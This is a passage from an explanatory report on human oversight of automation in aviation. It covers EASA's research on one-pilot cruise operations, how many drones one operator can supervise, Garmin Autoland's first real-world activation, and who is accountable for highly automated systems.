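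Kirwan regards the first six to twelve months of operation as critical for this monitoring, which also depends on people reporting their mistakes. He warns that a court could question controllers either for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. Controllers who fear this, or who believe managers will use recordings of their voice and eye movements against them, may report less. The provider should therefore agree with its staff in advance on who can see the data and for what purpose.

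Some changes make earlier evidence out of date. EASA expects developers to renew part of the evidence about a learned model when a conflict resolution tool moves from one control centre to another, even within the same organisation. The evidence about people needs the same review, because the second centre has different traffic, procedures and controllers. Updating the model can also make this evidence out of date. If controllers have learned to double-check aircraft with the new engine type and the updated model makes its mistakes elsewhere, they will be checking the wrong aircraft.

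## Reduced crews, fleets and operation without continuous supervision

A simulator trial tests someone who is at the display when the system makes a mistake. In some proposed operations, nobody monitors the system continuously. One pilot may fly alone while the other sleeps, an operator may have too many drones to follow at once, or a system may have to land an aircraft because its pilot has passed out.

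### One pilot at the controls in cruise

EU rules require two pilots on commercial jet flights. On long routes, airlines add a third or fourth so that the crew can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers want EASA to consider extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which a crew of two would take turns sleeping, leaving one pilot to fly alone for part of the cruise. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight, might follow.

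EASA commissioned a study, led by the Dutch research centre NLR, on whether flying with one pilot at the controls could be as safe as flying with two. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises the results on extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) covers single-pilot operations (SiPO) separately.

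For eMCO, the researchers considered what having one pilot alone would change in some 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments. The first experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the second, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and failures. In the concept they tested, one pilot was alone for 150 minutes at a time, including the time the other needed to wake up properly and be briefed.

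In the A320 experiment, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots flying had a manageable workload but said they were bored throughout. Many pilots in the survey said they had also dozed off in today's cockpits or seen a colleague do it, but a second pilot is normally there to notice.

A colleague also notices illness. In an older simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a human colleague. Eye trackers can measure drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may confuse them. Software that looks for illogical inputs has few inputs to check in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. A flight attendant could check the cockpit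 every 15 minutes, but if the pilot fell ill at a random moment between checks, the average delay would be 7.5 minutes, five times as long as a colleague would take. Cargo flights may also have no cabin crew to make these checks.

Rutten and colleagues put the probability that a pilot aged 55 to 65 suddenly becomes completely incapacitated at about 10⁻⁶. If that is a rate per flight hour, and the aircraft would crash unless somebody took over, then the monitor, the autopilot and the sleeping pilot could together fail in no more than about one in 1,000 such cases without exceeding the limit for catastrophic failures. Partial incapacitation is harder to detect, because a confused pilot may keep pressing buttons.

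A pilot who has just woken may be of little help at first because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. A fixed recovery period would keep a groggy pilot away from the controls, but most crews in the simulator had trouble following one. Several pilots called it artificial, especially if the captain was the one waking up.

The A320 crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period. This result offers limited reassurance because few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started, although for less than three minutes. The experiment did not test what happens when a fire wakes the pilot. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be harder still to handle. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully, and in that time the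 sleeping pilot would have to wake up, realise what was wrong and put on a mask.

The second pilot also catches mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the choice only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together using FOR-DEC, the method used by the AI cockpit aid discussed earlier. Such an aid might help a lone pilot choose better, but it could not independently check its own recommendation. Rutten and colleagues concluded that an aircraft system could cross-check some predictable tasks, but with current technology certainly not every task or decision.

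A more basic obstacle is that the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for all 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

### EASA's conclusion and the two sides

EASA concluded on its project page that, with current cockpit design and within the limits of the research, eMCO could not be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. This does not mean that the study measured a higher accident rate. Anyone who wants to remove a safeguard must show that something else replaces it, and nobody has yet done so for eMCO.

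The manufacturers argue that automation already allows long periods of cruise with one pilot, and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the absence of the second. They have a precedent in controlled rest, in which one pilot naps in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies alone. They can also point out that the study judged existing cockpits, but Rutten and colleagues could not assess the planned systems because the manufacturers had not supplied the details.

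The economic case is weak so far. The concept is meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, but the study projected no reduction because it assumed the legal limits on flight time would not change. The manufacturers' main benefit would therefore depend on a further rule change, which would need its own evidence on fatigue.

The pilots' associations oppose the idea more fundamentally. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization's assembly, the international pilots' federation IFALPA argued that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but cannot compensate for removing one of the pilots. It doubted that the risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. After the study came out, FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association considered the single-pilot idea stalled for now. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quoted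 a pilots' statement that safety must not give way to "commercial convenience".

The study supports the pilots' position on current aircraft, but IFALPA's doubt about the future goes beyond what the study found. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since manufacturers want to sell aircraft that need fewer pilots and the associations represent the people who would lose work.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) described the outcome of EASA's research as a pause. EASA now plans to concentrate on advanced cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. In the longer term, a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the pilots' alertness might allow new ways of operating, but only after it has been proven in normal two-pilot flights.

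That order makes sense because if a monitor fails to detect that one pilot is ill, the other can take over. The airline can also record how long the monitor and the other pilot each took to detect the illness. But airlines cannot learn from two-pilot flights how a pilot behaves after two hours alone, so eMCO would still need its own trials.

### How many drones one person can supervise

A sleeping colleague can at least return to the cockpit. A drone operator may be awake and well trained but busy with another aircraft. Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a measure called fan-out:

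$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time a drone can be left alone}}{\text{time each intervention takes}} + 1$$

If a drone can fly alone for 18 minutes and then needs two minutes of the operator's attention, the fan-out is 18 ÷ 2 + 1 = 10. While the first drone flies alone, the operator can help nine others for two minutes each, then return to the first when it next needs attention.

This works only if the drones need help in turn, and it leaves the operator no spare time. Real alerts come irregularly. Suppose an operator has ten drones that are more reliable, each raising an alert once every two hours. If each alert again takes two minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 118 ÷ 2 + 1 = 60, well above ten. The operator is busy for only 20 minutes in every 120, or a sixth of the time, so if the alerts come at random, about one in six will still arrive while the operator is dealing with another.

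Whether the wait matters depends on how soon harm would follow. The table shows the share of alerts that wait more than 30 seconds, assuming the operator handles them in the order they arrive.

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Alerts that wait more than 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 17% | 13% |
| 20 | 33% | 28% |
| 30 | 50% | 43% |

If the operator has to start handling an alert within 30 seconds to prevent harm, then with ten drones even an operator who makes no mistakes will be too late for 13% of alerts because of the queue. This exceeds the limit in the earlier cockpit example, where the crew was allowed to miss one error in ten when the effect was major.

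Two operators who share 20 drones handle alerts much better than two with ten each, because only about one alert in twenty arrives when both are busy. The drawback is that the operator who responds may know nothing about that drone's flight so far. Even if this adds a minute to every intervention, only about one alert in ten arrives when both are busy.

These figures assume that each drone's problems are independent of the others', but a storm could trigger all ten alerts at once. A single operator would then need 20 minutes to handle them, and the last drone would wait 18 minutes for help. No reasonable number of staff can cover such cases, so each drone needs a safe way to wait, such as circling, returning to base or landing at a site chosen beforehand. The designer should test that behaviour as the main protection and treat the operator's help as an addition.

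The formula also counts only the problems that the drone reports. If a learned model fails to detect that it has left its operational domain, it raises no alert, and the drone appears to need less help from its supervisor. A high fan-out can therefore be a sign of poor error detection.

In the United States, the ordinary rules for small drones limit a remote pilot to one aircraft at a time, but the FAA can waive that limit. Companies that stage light shows with hundreds of drones fly under such waivers. Their experience is of limited use for delivery fleets, because drones in a show follow a rehearsed plan over a small area and the operator can stop them all at once. Delivery drones fly different routes, and each may need a different response when a problem occurs.

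SORA, the risk assessment for drone flights, does not determine how many drones one operator can supervise, so an authority has to examine the operator's workload separately. It could ask for alert rates from trial flights, including the worst days, and then have operators work through a replay of a bad day in a simulator.

### Emergency landings without a pilot

Garmin's Autoland is for flights on which nobody may be able to respond. Its first reported use in a real emergency, the King Air landing near Denver mentioned earlier, was less clear-cut. FLYING's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that the aircraft left Aspen on 20 December 2025 with two pilots and no passengers, and lost pressure at 23,000 feet. The FAA said that the pilot lost contact with air traffic control and that the emergency system was activated, as quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely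 with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Garmin confirmed that the landing was successful, according to Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025).

Early reports suggested that the pilots had been incapacitated. *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (Aviation A2Z, 2025) reported that, according to the aircraft's operator, the pilots had remained conscious and capable throughout, and that US authorities were reviewing the event. According to *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* (heise online), the pilots decided to leave the system on. FLYING wrote that the system had activated automatically and that the pilots monitored it because flying conditions were complex.

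Machine learning does not appear in any of these accounts, and the task does not seem to require it. Conventional software can compare airports by runway length, weather and distance, and conventional autopilots have landed airliners for decades. Autoland is therefore a precedent for giving a machine authority in an emergency, but it provides no evidence that a learned model could be trusted with the same job.

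One successful landing is also weak evidence of reliability. By the same calculation as for simulator trials, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The tests before certification are much better evidence.

How reliable such a system needs to be depends on whether anyone else can land the aircraft. A system that failed once in ten landings would still save nine out of ten aircraft that would otherwise crash because their only pilot was unconscious. With two capable pilots on board, using the same system would be far more dangerous than letting them land. The criteria for automatic activation therefore matter a great deal. In the King Air, the system took over although the pilots could still fly, but they could have switched it off.

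If the only pilot awake on an airliner collapsed, similar technology could keep the aircraft safe until the other pilot took over. It would not provide a second opinion on the choice of airport, and it might not react to a pilot who was confused but still active.

EASA assigns the AI level by a system's full capability. A landing system of this kind must work when nobody can intervene, so if it did use machine learning, that requirement would point to Level 3, even though the pilots near Denver were able to intervene.

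### Who is accountable at Level 3

The drone operator who waits for alerts provides the remote oversight that the draft Issue 03 proposes for Level 3. The alternative, delegated oversight, relies on an independent system. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* says this system emulates a watchful person.

One advantage of such a system over a person is that developers can test it on thousands of staged errors. This is impractical with crews, who would become suspicious after the first one. The errors would still have to be varied and realistic. Developers can stage only the errors they think of, and if they also built the main system, they may overlook the same things in both.

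The blog post also says the draft allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside the real operation to collect data. Version 4 of the conflict tool could calculate turns for months while controllers continued to separate the traffic. This would reveal many bad turns at no risk, but not how traffic across a whole sector would develop under the tool's control, because the aircraft would be following the controllers' instructions.

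According to the same post, the human is still mainly responsible at Level 2B. The draft does not appear to settle who is accountable at Level 3. EASA's September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities includes "Who remains responsible for the decision or action" among the questions on advanced automation that authorities might ask applicants. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that human operators should always have ultimate responsibility, but that does not identify which human.

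Suppose one drone in the fleet of ten crashes because the operator was helping another drone and took a minute to respond to its alert. The operator did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the crash. The company chose how many drones to assign to one person, and the designer decided what a drone does until the operator responds. If the law held the operator accountable anyway, the company and the designer would have less reason to prevent such crashes, even though they are the ones who could.

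A fairer arrangement would assign responsibility according to what each party could control:

- The designer would answer for how the system behaves inside its operational domain, and for whether it detects when it has left it.
- The airline or drone company would answer for staffing, for the conditions in which it uses the system, and for monitoring it in service.
- The end user would answer for responding properly to alerts that left enough time to act.

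This would not resolve every case. An end user might say that an alert was unclear, and the designer might reply that the company had cut the training. Investigators could decide between them only if the recordings showed when the alert appeared and what else the user was doing at the time. The parties would also have to agree on the division of responsibility before operations begin, since each has a reason to blame the others after an accident.

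### What professionals and the public accept

Aviation professionals whom EASA surveyed in 2024 and 2025 were also concerned about accountability, as well as AI's performance, its negative effects on people, data protection and safety. Berlenga (2025) reported the results in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*. According to the summary in EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, respondents' ratings of eight hypothetical uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance averaged 4.4 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses.

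Respondents counted towards the two-thirds figure if they rejected even one of the eight scenarios, so it could be reached without broad opposition to any of them. If each respondent had a 13% chance of rejecting any given scenario, independently of the others, about two-thirds would reject at least one. The same figure could arise if two-thirds of respondents rejected the same scenario and accepted the other seven. The rejection rate for each scenario is more useful to a regulator, especially if rates are reported separately for systems that advise and systems that act.

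EASA said that the results would feed into its work on AI and that it planned further public consultations. Money.ro, a Romanian news site, reported that EASA was preparing a survey of the general public for 2026, and no results appear to be available yet. It will cover five scenarios:

- automatic safe landing of drones;
- managing air traffic before flights take place;
- predicting when aircraft need maintenance;
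- aircraft that taxi by themselves between the runway and the terminal;
- planning airport operations, such as assigning gates and handling delays.

EASA wants to know whether people would let AI make decisions as well as recommendations, and whether they think operators must be able to intervene at any moment. It will compare the public's answers with those of the professionals. A system the public approves of would still have to pass every technical test for certification. None of the five scenarios involves an airliner with one pilot asleep, so EASA would have to ask passengers about that separately.
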